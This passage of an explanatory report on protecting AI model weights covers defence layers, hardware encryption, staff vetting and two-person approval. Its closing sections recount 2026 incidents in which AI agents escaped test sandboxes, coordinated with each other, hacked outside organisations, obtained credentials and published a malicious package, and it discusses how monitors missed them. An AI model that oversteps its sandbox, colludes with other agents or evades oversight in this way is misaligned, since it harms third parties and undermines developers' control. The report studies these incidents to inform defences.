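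Revoking keys is risky because a developer could destroy the wrong one. RAND's SL5 benchmark rules out any alternative way of recovering a key, since a thief could use it too, and a developer following that rule would lose the weights for good. Northmoor's instructions have a second person confirm that the encrypted backup still opens before anyone destroys a key.

Once the weights have been stolen, the remaining measures only help trace them. RAND expects developers to report severe breaches to law enforcement. Brown and colleagues tested forensic watermarks, which are marks hidden in the weights, and found them cheap and reasonably hard to remove. Northmoor puts a different mark in each copy. If a stolen model turns up, the mark should show whether it came from the research cluster, a rented data centre or the reseller.

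Every three months, Northmoor gives the analyst on call a realistic alarm and measures how long it takes to disconnect the right system. These drills test only the response, and separate simulated thefts test the cap and the alarms. In the first drill, at 3 a.m. on a Saturday, the analyst recognised the problem within 20 minutes but then waited nine hours for approval from a director who was on a flight. Northmoor then let analysts disconnect systems without approval. In the second, the team disconnected the cluster in 15 minutes but revoked a key that the public service also used, leaving customers without service for six hours. The third took 70 minutes and caused no damage. Northmoor allows a full day for the response when it calculates its cap, and it will lower the cap if a future drill takes longer.

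## Building layers that fail independently

Northmoor's outbound data cap still works when an intruder controls every server in the training cluster, because a separate device on the network cable enforces it. But if the account that manages the servers can also change that device's settings, an intruder who steals the account can both take over the servers and remove the cap.

### What counts as a layer

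RAND defines an independent layer as one that should "remain secure even if all other layers are completely undermined". Its benchmarks require two such layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. From SL3 upwards, a developer must assume that attackers have some access or ability it did not expect. They may be insiders, have a zero-day, or have spent longer studying the system than its designers did. Nobody can know in advance which protection this will defeat, so another must still work when that one fails.

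The required number of layers rises with the number of zero-days the attacker is likely to have. An OC3 group occasionally has one, OC4 attackers probably have many, and an OC5 operation can keep producing new ones. RAND gives no calculation for the figures two, four and eight. It also leaves security teams to decide which measures make up a layer, so a developer could claim eight layers by defining the term loosely.

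Testing makes it harder to overcount layers. RAND wants testers to attack each layer separately, and it treats the failure of one as a failure of the whole system's security, even if the weights were never in danger. This strictness is useful because layers can stop working without anyone noticing. Suppose each of four layers has a 20 per cent chance per year of failing silently because of a software change or a forgotten setting. After three years, each has a 49 per cent chance of having failed, so on average about two of the four have failed. If an exercise checks only whether testers can get the weights out, they would still be unable to do so about 94 per cent of the time, because one working layer is enough to stop them.

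### How a shared weakness changes the odds

If each layer fails against 10 per cent of attempts and the failures are independent, two layers both fail in 1 per cent of attempts (0.1 × 0.1), and four all fail in 0.01 per cent. If all the layers depend on one administrator account, and attackers get hold of it in 2 per cent of attempts, the chance that all n layers fail rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1ⁿ.

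| Layers | Chance of theft, no shared weakness | Chance of theft, 2 per cent shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 2.0% |

With the shared account in place, going from two layers to eight removes only a third of the risk. With two layers, removing the account's power over both would cut the risk from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. Halving the chance that attackers get the account would cut the risk to 1.99 per cent, slightly better than adding six layers would.

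Login systems often create this kind of weakness. RAND cites a 2022 breach at Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, that affected hundreds of its customers. It also cites Chinese spies who obtained a Microsoft signing key that let them forge logins to customers' email accounts. A company with several careful protections behind its login could still have been exposed if they all accepted that login as proof of identity.

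Layers can also fail together without sharing an account, because the same attacker faces all of them. Suppose nine attackers in ten defeat any given layer 2 per cent of the time, while the tenth, who is more skilled, succeeds 82 per cent of the time. The average failure rate is still 10 per cent, but two layers now fail together in 6.8 per cent of attempts and four in 4.5 per cent, nearly always against the skilled attacker. Northmoor estimates failure rates separately for OC3 and OC4 because an average over all the attacks it sees would mostly reflect amateurs.

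### One theft attempt, five protections

Suppose a criminal group has an engineer's password and controls his laptop. The engineer is one of the eight people who can read the weights on Northmoor's training cluster.

The login is the first layer that should stop the group. Northmoor requires a physical security key as well as a password, and the engineer must touch the key again for each sensitive action. The weak point is the company directory, which records who may log in and with which key. A directory administrator could register a second key in the engineer's name.

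The network should also stop the group, because the cluster accepts connections only from a few workstations in a locked room, and the laptop isn't one of them. But the list of permitted workstations is in the same directory.

If the intruders reach a server in the cluster anyway, allowlisting should block any program they bring to copy the weights. The update system sends the list of approved programs to all the servers, and its administrators log in through the directory. Anyone who controls an administrator's account can approve the copying program on every server at once.

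At the hardware level, the weight files are encrypted on disk, and a key server gives the decryption key only to chips running approved software. Northmoor discovered the server's seven administrators when it counted the accounts that could decrypt the weights. These administrators also log in through the directory.

The last protection is the outbound cap, whose settings staff can change only at a keypad in a locked cabinet.

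Northmoor had counted five layers. An intruder who takes over the right directory account can defeat four of them, so by RAND's definition those four count as one and Northmoor has two layers, the minimum for SL3. It needs four by January 2028, when its plan extends to OC4 attackers. It therefore gives the network equipment and the key server their own administrator accounts, separate from the directory and from each other, which staff can use only from dedicated laptops. Requiring two people to authorise directory changes also helps, provided that one administrator can't create an account to act as the second approver.

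That makes four layers, not five, because the login and the allowlisting still depend on the directory. They would count as one layer even without it, because once the machine's own protections have failed, an intruder who can run any program on the server doesn't need to log in.

Northmoor found these links by listing what each protection depends on, including accounts, software, suppliers, electricity and staff, then looking for entries that appeared more than once. The directory appeared four times. The exercise took two people a week and cost far less than a new security product.

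### Encryption, signed code and attestation

At SL1, RAND requires at least 128-bit encryption for weights in storage and in transit over untrusted networks. A billion machines each trying a billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try every 128-bit key, so a thief will look for the key instead. SL2 requires 256-bit encryption for stored weights and, more usefully, a key management system, which prevents engineers from leaving keys in readable files.

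Encryption in storage protects the weights on a stolen drive or backup, and encryption in transit protects them from someone tapping a cable. Neither protects weights in use, because accelerators, the chips that run AI models, must calculate with the unencrypted numbers. The remaining hardware measures try to ensure that only the right accelerator, running the right software, can decrypt them.

With signed code, the developer uses a secret key to compute a signature for each approved program, and the accelerator checks the signature with a matching public key before running the program. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires signatures for everything that runs on an accelerator in a weight enclave, including the small programs that perform single operations. The accelerator must accept only firmware (the software built into a device) signed by the manufacturer, even when an intruder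 fully controls the host, the ordinary computer the accelerator is attached to. An intruder who can replace the firmware can turn off most of the chip's other protections.

A signature shows who approved a program but not whether it is harmless. If a reviewer at Northmoor signs flawed code, every accelerator will run it. The signing key is another shared dependency. Northmoor keeps it on a device with no network connection, and the directory administrators can't reach it.

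Attestation is a machine's cryptographic proof of what it is running. At Northmoor it works like this:

1. As an accelerator starts up, its hardware computes a fingerprint of each piece of firmware it loads.
2. The accelerator signs the fingerprints with an identity key that the manufacturer embedded in the chip and that the host can't read.
3. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved versions.
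4. If they match, the key server sends the decryption key in a form that only that accelerator can read.

An intruder who controls the host can block the report but can't forge it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also calls for accelerators working together on one model to authenticate each other this way before they exchange any data.

The attestation report describes the software that the accelerator loaded at startup. It can't show that the software has no flaws, or that nobody has exploited one since. The draft therefore calls for developers to keep repeating the check and to log the results so that tampering can be detected. Northmoor's key server also needs the right list of approved versions, because if an administrator adds a malicious version, its attestation will still be valid.

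### Confidential computing and its gaps

Confidential computing combines these measures with a trusted execution environment, an area of the chip that the host can't read. RAND includes it in SL4 but sets three conditions, because a chip can offer the feature without protecting weights. The environment must resist physical attacks. The key that encrypts the weights must originate in the environment and never leave it. The environment must run only audited, signed code that decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs nothing except the response.

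Northmoor's system fails the second condition because its key server holds copies of the keys. If the system met the condition, key administrators would lose their power over the running copies, but Northmoor would have to prepare the weights separately for each protected area, and adding machines on a busy day would take longer.

According to the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the Blackwell accelerators made by NVIDIA, the dominant supplier, rely on a protected area in the host's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code. A flaw in that processor could therefore undo the accelerator's protection too, so the two aren't independent layers. The draft calls for the accelerator to control its own memory. It would have to block the host's access before decrypting incoming data, and restore it only after encrypting the results.

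Commercial suppliers also exclude physical attacks from what their confidential computing is meant to stop. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for tamper protection around the chip's compute units and memory, possibly including a mechanism that erases the data when it detects tampering. It also calls for developers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, checking that the host can't read the memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. The draft lists as an open question whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

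*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes two further gaps. Confidential computing on accelerators controls who may read the memory but leaves its contents unencrypted, because decrypting the weights at every step would slow the model too much. The protection also extends no further than the supplier's own high-speed connections. The largest protected group the paper mentions is one rack of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, so data that travels between racks over ordinary networks needs separate encryption. If a model is spread across several machines, a single machine without confidential computing breaks the protection.

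Confidential computing adds an estimated delay of roughly 10 to 20 per cent, based on earlier measurements. At that rate, a five-second answer would take 5.5 to 6 seconds. Northmoor accepts this because confidential computing still stops an intruder who has taken over the host's operating system, a much more common problem than someone with a probe inside the rack. Northmoor counts the feature as part of its hardware layer but doesn't claim that the layer withstands physical attack.

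For SL5, RAND proposes a more drastic device, a tamperproof module that would hold the weights themselves, not just their keys. The module could run and fine-tune the model, but its hardware would have no way to output the weights. The idea comes from the devices that guard the most important signing keys on the internet. RAND thought this far more robust than its other proposals, but knew of no existing version. It left open how the modules would exchange weights during training, and how to stop a user from working out the weights through permitted requests. The specification also needs work, since it calls for "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for encryption hardware, which has only four levels.

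### Scrambling the weights in memory

*CloakLM* is a software defence for accelerators whose memory is unencrypted. It is designed against an attacker outside the host who can read raw memory or tap the connection between host and accelerator. Ordinary software makes that attacker's work easier by loading a model's parts in order and placing them in long unbroken stretches of memory.

Jain and colleagues break up this pattern by loading the parts in random order, scattering them across memory in two-megabyte pages, and filling the connection with meaningless traffic. The model still runs normally because the host keeps a map of where everything is. In the two configurations where they measured it, the share of the model in unbroken stretches fell from over 90 per cent to under 3 per cent.

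They then tried two attacks. In the first, they copied the accelerator's memory and tried different page orders until the model gave a known correct answer. Without scrambling, they rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours. With it, they couldn't rebuild even 64 MB in that time, because the 32 pages that hold 64 MB can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. The second attack taps the connection. It needs special equipment, so they only emulated it, and they used a small classifier instead of a language model. The stolen copy's accuracy fell from about 90 per cent to about 50 per cent, which is no better than chance.

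Jain and colleagues measured only a small slowdown. They found no measurable delay in the model's answers, but loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, and shuffling the memory took about 1.5 seconds per accelerator. If the same loading rate holds for larger models, one of Northmoor's 500 GB copies would take about nine minutes longer to load. The tests used models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, so Northmoor would have to measure the delays on its own model.

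The security result is harder to rely on than the cost result. Trying every page order is a crude attack, and a better one might use statistical patterns in the weights to identify which pages belong together. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that determined attackers may get around the method, which aims to make theft more expensive, not impossible. An intruder who controls the host can also read the map, so scrambling fails RAND's test for an independent layer. It is still a cheap addition for a developer that rents machines and trusts its own software more than the building that houses them. Northmoor plans to try it in its two rented data centres.

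### Two encryptors from different suppliers

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires each link between sites in its isolated network to have at least two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers. The second device encrypts the output of the first, so a spy who can break one device's encryption must also break the other's to read the data. The US National Security Agency calls this the "Rule of Two".

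Using two identical devices would mainly protect against one of them breaking down or being misconfigured, since a design flaw would affect both. If an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of knowing a usable flaw in any one product, they have the same chance of defeating two identical devices, but only a 0.25 per cent chance of defeating two unrelated ones.

A supplier can also be the attacker. RAND cites Operation Rubicon, in which the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned a Swiss maker of encryption machines and read its customers' messages. Adding more machines from that company would not have protected customers from its owners.

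Devices from two different brands may contain the same software. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 21 reported high-severity flaws in nine years, according to RAND. The SL5 draft's definition of different suppliers covers only the companies that make the devices, so Northmoor also asks each bidder which encryption library and main chip its product uses. Two of the four bidders' products used the same library.

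The second device makes the link less reliable. If each device is out of action 0.1 per cent of the time and blocks all traffic when it fails, the link is down for about 17.5 hours a year instead of 8.8. Engineers may be tempted to restore service by bypassing a broken encryptor, which would remove its protection. Northmoor keeps a spare of each model on site and has destroyed the bypass cable that the installers left behind.

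### Walls, racks and radio waves

A thief inside the building can avoid the login and the network. According to a report that RAND cites, thieves robbed a shared data centre in Chicago in 2007, and it had been robbed before. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every path from a public space to the machines. At SL4, guards and electronic systems must stop even two people acting together from reaching the weights without further approval. At SL5, staff inspect the equipment about once a week for drill holes, replaced cables and unfamiliar devices.

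Two locked doors are not independent if the same badge system opens both. Northmoor's outer and inner doors both used the company directory to decide whose badge to accept. Northmoor has replaced the inner lock with one that guards operate from inside after checking a printed list.

A spy may be able to learn what electronic equipment is doing without going inside, because the equipment gives off faint radio signals and its power use changes as it works. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* therefore borrows from the US rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling must form a complete enclosure with radio shielding, special equipment must smooth the power supply, and nobody may use wireless devices inside. Windows are allowed only where safety rules require them. Even cables carrying encrypted data from an enclave must run through hardened, alarmed pipes when they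 leave the protected area.

Inside this shell, the racks that process the most sensitive weights need their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* gives two reasons for this second shield. The second shield still works if the building's shielding fails, and an advanced AI model might learn to send messages by varying the signals its hardware gives off. The draft leaves open whether every rack needs the full 100 decibels, and how to separate power, cooling and fire protection when several protected areas share them.

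Shielded buildings are expensive, and Northmoor probably doesn't need one because it doesn't plan for OC5. It is following RAND's cheaper advice for SL4 to keep the machines away from windows, thin shared walls and rooms with other people's equipment.

### When another tool makes things worse

Critics of layered security object that every added tool can itself be attacked. For example, hackers who broke into Verkada, a security camera company, gained access to 150,000 cameras, including some in Tesla factories. RAND partly agrees. It warns developers at the lowest security levels that home-made security tools are more likely to add flaws than to fix them, and considers more custom work justified only from SL3 upwards, on top of well-established systems.

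An extra layer can make theft more likely if it gives attackers a new way in. Suppose Northmoor has two independent layers that each fail 10 per cent of the time, so the chance of theft is 1 per cent. A third independent layer of the same quality would cut it to 0.1 per cent. But suppose the third layer is a monitoring program with full control of every server, and attackers have a 1 per cent chance of taking it over and getting past everything. The total chance of theft is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 1.1 per cent, which is slightly higher than with two layers.

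The program is worth adding only if the chance of such a takeover is below about 0.9 per cent. If Northmoor had started with only one layer, the limit would be about 9 per cent. The same product can therefore help a poorly protected company and harm a well-protected one, and the case for each new tool gets weaker as protection improves.

The best answer to the critics is to choose tools that are of little use to an attacker who compromises them. An attacker who takes over one of two encryptors in series gets only data that the other has encrypted. A one-way connection that carries logs to a separate network gives an intruder on that network no path back to the servers. The monitoring program doesn't meet this standard, because an attacker who controls it can run commands on every machine. Northmoor bought a version that can only read and report, but staff now have to walk to a console to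 deal with what it finds.

Variety has a similar drawback. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* reproduces a NIST warning that using many different technologies adds complexity that can lead to mistakes. A team that knows one firewall well may configure it better than two it only partly understands. The draft standard requires supplier variety only for the encryptors between sites, and elsewhere calls for it where feasible. Northmoor takes much the same approach and uses a single operating system on its servers.

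### Why each route needs its own layers

A layer protects only against attacks that have to pass through it. Someone who taps a running machine, for example, doesn't have to break the encryption on its disks. RAND therefore doesn't let strong defences against one kind of attack make up for weak ones against another.

Each layer on a route multiplies the thief's chance of success by a fraction. The chances for separate routes roughly add up, so the weakest route dominates the total. The table assumes that the thief tries each route once and that each layer fails 10 per cent of the time.

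| Route to Northmoor's weights | Layers in the way | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Remote break-in to the training cluster | Login and allowlisting; network; hardware; outbound cap | 0.01% |
| Stealing a drive | Building; encryption | 1% |
| Tapping a running machine | Building | 10% |

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 10.9 per cent. If Northmoor increased the layers against remote break-ins from four to eight, the chance would still be 10.9 per cent. One more layer against tapping would cut it to 2 per cent.

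Companies tend to spend in the wrong place because their security teams are mostly software specialists, who see remote attacks every day and know how to improve defences against them. Northmoor's team had asked for $400,000 for another network monitoring system. Northmoor instead spent the money on a night guard and on locked, alarmed racks that cut the power when someone opens them without permission.

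## Staff, suppliers and AI agents with legitimate access

Every layer of defence around Northmoor's weights has to let some people through so that they can run the model. When one of the eight engineers on the training cluster logs in with her own key at a permitted workstation and starts an approved program, the login, network and allowlisting controls all work as intended without stopping her. If she wants to steal the weights, the remaining obstacles are the outbound cap, the guard who might ask about the drive in her bag, and any colleague who has to approve what she does.

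An outsider who has taken over an employee's account or workstation looks like that employee to Northmoor's systems, so rules that limit what an employee can do alone also limit the outsider. They often work better against the outsider, who doesn't know the employee's colleagues and can't explain a strange request when one of them walks over to the employee's desk. Northmoor can therefore justify spending on insider measures even if it trusts all its employees.

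### Two people for each sensitive action

Anthropic reported in 2025 that it required two-party authorisation for access to model weights. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* lets each organisation choose which commands need two people, but stresses operations on the most sensitive models and on the keys that protect them. For operations on weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian, someone vetted at the highest level. Northmoor requires two people for decrypting or copying a weight file, changing the company directory, adding a program to the allowlist and moving the weights on a drive.

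A written rule requiring a second signature needs a technical method to enforce it. The draft standard names two. In an approval workflow, the system holds a command until a second person confirms it from a separate account. With split knowledge, the developer divides a key into parts that are useless alone. The simplest version gives one person a random number and the other the difference between that number and the key, using arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. Each part looks random, and both are needed to recover the key.

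An administrator may be able to switch off an approval workflow, but if a key is split between several people, he can't recover the parts he never had. Until recently, either of the two engineers who hold the keys to Northmoor's encrypted backup could open it alone. Northmoor has now split the key into three parts, any two of which can open the backup, so it will still be recoverable if someone who holds one part resigns.

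The benefit of the two-person rule depends mostly on whether the second person checks the request. With 24 people at a 0.2 per cent risk each, Northmoor's yearly chance of theft was 4.7 per cent. If a theft needs two such people, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. But if approvers accept 35 per cent of bad requests without reading them, one thief is often enough, and the chance rises to about 1.7 per cent.

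The 35 per cent comes from a month-long test in which Northmoor's security team sent 20 false requests through the normal system, each with an obvious fault such as a missing reason. Approvers accepted seven. They were handling about 90 requests a day, mostly for routine restarts, and typically spent 11 seconds on each. The auditor who had found no faulty approvals in a sample of 60 couldn't have told whether approvers were reading the requests, because a legitimate request looks sound either way.

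Northmoor took restarts off the list, which left about six requests a day, and chose approvers from outside the requester's team. Anyone approving a full copy must also phone the requester. In the next test, approvers accepted one of 20 false requests. Twenty requests are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the improvement is probably real.

Anthropic had a comparable problem reviewing training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how automated monitors flagged faulty environments, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so the faulty environments stayed in use for longer. By spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them.

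NIST's guidance, which the SL5 draft reproduces, suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder. It also recommends considering the danger of requiring two approvals when safety demands an immediate response. Northmoor's analysts can therefore still disconnect a cluster without a second approval.

### Access that expires

If Northmoor's 24 people had permanent access, their accounts could open the weights for a combined 210,240 hours a year. If each person instead requested six four-hour sessions a month, that would fall to 6,912 hours, or about 3 per cent as much. Someone with a stolen login would then have to wait for an open session or make a request that a colleague would see.

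Time-limited access is less effective against a dishonest engineer, who can request a session when she has real work to do. Her request still leaves a record of her stated purpose, which the security team can compare with what she did.

Programs have access too. In a security effort that began in April 2026, Anthropic cut the number of both human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Northmoor's backup program runs at 2 a.m. and can't give an approver a reason for each request, so it gets a fixed 30-minute access window each night.

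### Five levels of staff

The SL5 draft assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. Checks, monitoring and obligations increase with the level.

| Level | Checks | Monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2, starting with ordinary corporate access | Background form; repeated every 18 months at SenL-1 | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
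| SenL-3 | Background form | More intensive | Also: report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also: interviews with the employee and referees | More intensive again | Also: give notice of travel; acknowledge two-party authorisation |
| SenL-5, custodians of weights | The same interviews; repeated every 13 months | Intensive monitoring of their use of the most restricted systems | Also: special rules for custodians; restrictions after they leave |

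The draft models its background form on the SF-86, the US security clearance questionnaire, and applies it to all five levels. If Northmoor assigned SenL-5 to its seven key administrators and the 24 people who can read the weights, and SenL-1 to everyone else, it would have to screen about 340 people a year.

Only SenL-5 staff may enter the rooms that house the protected network without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Suppose Northmoor needs such a room staffed day and night. A week has 168 hours, and an employee works about 34 of them after allowing for holidays and illness, so keeping two people in the room takes ten employees. The two-person rule reduces the risk from each employee but can increase the number of people with access, which security staff are also trying to reduce.

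### An engineer who worked for someone else

The rules on second jobs and foreign contacts address a type of theft that has already happened at an AI company. A federal grand jury indicted Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, in March 2024 for allegedly stealing trade secrets while secretly working for two technology companies in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China* (2026) reports that prosecutors said he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents. The documents concerned AI chips and infrastructure, not model weights.

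On 29 January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage after three hours of deliberation, Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported. Each theft count carries a maximum sentence of 10 years and each espionage count 15 years, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026).

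An outbound cap would hardly have slowed this theft. 2,000 pages of plain text take up roughly six megabytes, which would pass through Northmoor's cap in under four minutes. Disclosure rules are also weak here, because someone who secretly works for another company is unlikely to declare it. They do help once the employer finds out, since it can suspend the person's access for failing to declare the job, without first proving theft. The criminal case took 22 months from indictment to verdict.

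### What vetting misses and what it costs

A private company vetting an applicant can check only the records the law lets it see. It can't search an intelligence agency's files, for instance, to find out whether the applicant's former colleague was a foreign intelligence officer. The SL5 draft calls private vetting "inherently limited" and says developers may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. This is one reason it gives for two-party authorisation, which limits the damage when vetting has failed.

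Tightening the checks soon excludes honest people. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 works for a foreign state, and Northmoor's screening flags 30 per cent of such applicants and 5 per cent of the others. Out of 1,000 applicants, it would flag about 50 honest people and, on average, 0.3 spies. Rejecting everyone flagged would exclude those 50 candidates and still miss most of the spies. Northmoor instead gives flagged applicants a second interview, and sometimes a post without access to the weights.

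NIST notes that visible resentment and conflict with colleagues precede some insider crimes, so personnel records can help a security team decide which current staff to monitor. But most people who quarrel with their manager never steal anything. NIST also warns that using these records could raise significant privacy concerns, and says lawyers should be involved. At Northmoor, the security team can see an employee's personnel file only if a technical warning already exists and a lawyer agrees.

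Security controls on staff also harm research culture in ways that are harder to measure. A researcher may speak to 40 foreign colleagues at a conference abroad, and reporting each conversation would take an evening. Some researchers would stop going to conferences or stop reporting their conversations. Restrictions on later jobs may put off the people a developer most wants to hire, because they have the most offers. Heavy monitoring is meant to detect resentment among staff, but it can also cause it.

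These burdens are easier to justify for 31 people than for 500. Northmoor therefore applies the full obligations only to staff with access to the weights or keys, and asks them to report approaches and unusual interest, not every foreign acquaintance. Its confidential line for employees under pressure depends on the same restraint, because employees are unlikely to report a blackmail attempt if those who do usually lose their jobs.

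### Data centres, contractors and borrowed software

Northmoor rents two data centres, and its reseller keeps a copy of the model on a cloud company's premises. Technicians whom Northmoor didn't hire have physical access to the machines in those buildings, and commercial confidential computing isn't designed to stop physical attacks.

The SL5 draft extends its staff rules to outside workers. It assigns sensitivity levels to outside developers' personnel, and it requires a visiting technician without SenL-5 to be escorted throughout the visit and everything the technician does to be logged. The escort has to understand the work well enough to tell a repair from sabotage. If technicians visit Northmoor's racks four times a week for three hours each time, escorting them takes 624 hours a year, more than a third of one hardware engineer's time.

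Suppliers have their own suppliers, so the draft calls for developers to pass their security terms down through each contract. It also calls for them to examine who owns a supplier and whether that supplier can assess its subcontractors. When Northmoor asked its reseller for the names of everyone who could reach the model, the reseller left out the firm that maintained the cloud company's servers at night.

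Contractors can use a separate channel that lacks the usual controls. Anthropic first deployed filters to block help with biological weapons in May 2025 but did not run them on contractors' chats until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That gap concerned misuse of a model, not theft of its weights, but a developer could make the same mistake with a security control. Northmoor therefore now checks each control separately on every channel that outsiders use.

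Software packages have more access to a developer's systems than most visitors do. On 11 May 2026, attackers compromised TanStack, a widely used open-source library, in an attack that affected two employee devices at OpenAI. The company found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data, compromised its production systems or taken intellectual property, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices*. It still required users of its Mac applications to update them by a deadline, as a precaution against fake software passed off as OpenAI's. The finding is OpenAI's own, but it fits the aim developers should have of preventing a compromised package on a laptop from affecting other systems.

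Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes how one of the company's own models published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, during a test. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that installs packages to scan them, and Anthropic reports that the model obtained that company's credentials.

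Northmoor waits seven days before it accepts a new version of any outside package, which would have kept this one out. The delay also holds back security fixes, so two engineers can review an urgent one by hand and admit it the same day. Approved packages go into an internal store, and the machines in the clusters download from there without contacting the internet.

OpenAI ran an internal package store for similar reasons. It became central to the most serious of the 2026 incidents with AI agents.

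### Why an AI agent counts as an insider

An AI agent is a model that completes tasks by taking a series of actions on its own, such as writing and running code. Inside a developer's network, it has a working login, a legitimate reason to be there and the chance to learn how the systems fit together, which are the same things that make a human insider dangerous. It can also run continuously, and a developer may run thousands of copies at once. The copies share the same training, so a flaw in one is likely to be present in all.

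An AI agent can cause harm without hostile aims. It may break a rule because that seems the quickest way to finish its task, or an outsider may steer it by planting instructions in text it reads. The SL5 draft describes misaligned or compromised models as "a distinct form of insider threat". It argues that defences against states also address much of this threat, and leaves measures specific to AI for a later version.

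Permissions are the practical difficulty with AI agents, because an agent often runs with the access of whoever started it. Northmoor found that six of the 24 people who can read its weights were running coding agents under their own accounts. Those six agents had the same access, but the company had not recorded them as insiders.

In three incidents made public between July and September 2026, AI agents got past the limits developers had set for them. By the companies' own accounts, none was a theft of the developer's weights.

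### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol without the safeguards on its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately in sandboxes with no internet access. Instead, they exchanged messages, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Other agents then attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

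OpenAI had assumed that a sandbox without a direct internet connection was isolated. But the agents could reach the shared package store, which was connected to the internet and ran software with undiscovered flaws. Many workloads also used the same credentials for the store. Several protections therefore depended on one service.

An internal OpenAI team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alarm led responders to more of this activity, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI rebuilt the package store after an outage in early July, but the leaders of that response didn't realise the messages were significant, and testing resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

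OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an exchange between two agents that is directly relevant to two-party authorisation. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after the other posted "GO" on their message board. The second agent had no authority to approve anything. Some other agents refused to take part, but a control can't rely on agents refusing. At Northmoor, only a person can approve an agent's request.

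OpenAI has since put high-risk code into more strongly isolated virtual machines, added two separate layers of network restriction and begun removing or hardening the shared services. It also extended chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, to all training and testing in which its stronger models use tools. If responders to the most severe alerts can't show within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

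OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do worse on the next one.

To secure the research model itself, the company also moved the saved versions into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the keys. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything using this family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they shut down another saved version they had overlooked.

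OpenAI reported no theft of its weights but didn't expressly rule one out. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate the findings. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate analysis, but OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents continued attacking OpenAI's own network until 19 July, and that last week matters most for assessing the risk to the weights.

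### Anthropic's open test environment

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported that in six of them, Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The tests ran in an environment belonging to the security company Irregular, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left internet access open. Anthropic had assumed that the environment was sealed and had told the models so.

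The models responded differently to signs that the targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of a company's data. Claude Mythos 5, which published the malicious package, wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped. Anthropic says that no model copied itself out and that the test machines had no access to its sensitive internal systems, so the incidents did not involve the weights.

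Neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it could reach had detected the incidents at the time, the earliest of which dated from April. US Representative Casar's office published a letter to Anthropic arguing that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic found them within two days of starting its review, which suggests that the evidence was easy to find once somebody looked.

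In August, Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It added software that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside evaluators who test models with reduced safeguards must now commit to using sealed environments by default, checking the configuration before every evaluation, telling the model what is off limits, and monitoring each run live. They should also confirm that a task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible one tend to look for workarounds. At OpenAI, 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board in July came from a group of 198 that no model had ever solved.

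Anthropic first described the episode as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. In its August post, it gave more weight to the models' recklessness and self-serving reasoning. It conceded in a later assessment that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. These audits are the closest equivalent to a background check for a model, and they seem to have similar limits.

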